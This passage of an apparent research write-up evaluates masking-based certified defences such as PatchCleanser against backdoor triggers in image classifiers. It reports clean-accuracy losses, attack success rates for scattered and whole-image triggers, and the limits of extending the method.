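
The same rule protects clean accuracy. When predictions for a clean image differ across masks, the rule returns the most common one, which is usually the true class.

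The modified version takes a majority vote when the second-round predictions disagree, instead of rejecting the mask. This recovered far more triggered images but reduced clean accuracy by about 30 to 45 percentage points compared with no defence. The drop is probably because a mask covering an important part of a clean image can produce a wrong class, which a second mask rarely corrects, so the vote returns that wrong class. The modified version also loses the guarantee, since a majority of the second-round predictions can be wrong even when the one involving m* is correct.

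The choice of network may explain part of the poor result on CIFAR-10. Xiang and colleagues enlarged the images to 224×224 pixels and fine-tuned large pretrained networks, whereas *Mask and Restore* used a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. Training on partly covered images would probably help too, but a user who cannot retrain the model must rely on its existing tolerance to masks.

Scattered triggers do not meet the other condition. The label-consistent attack, which marks all four corners of the image, succeeded on 99.9% of traffic signs with PatchCleanser and 94.7% without a defence. The input-aware attack, which often splits its trigger into several pieces, still succeeded on 73.8% of CIFAR-10 images with PatchCleanser.

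In principle, a defender can extend the method by treating each combination of four masks as one larger mask. With 36 masks this gives about 82,000 combinations, and the classifier would have to recognise the image with any two of them in place. In the 224-pixel example, two combinations could hide up to 65% of the image. For a trigger that covers the whole image, such as WaNet's warp, the mask would have to hide all of it.
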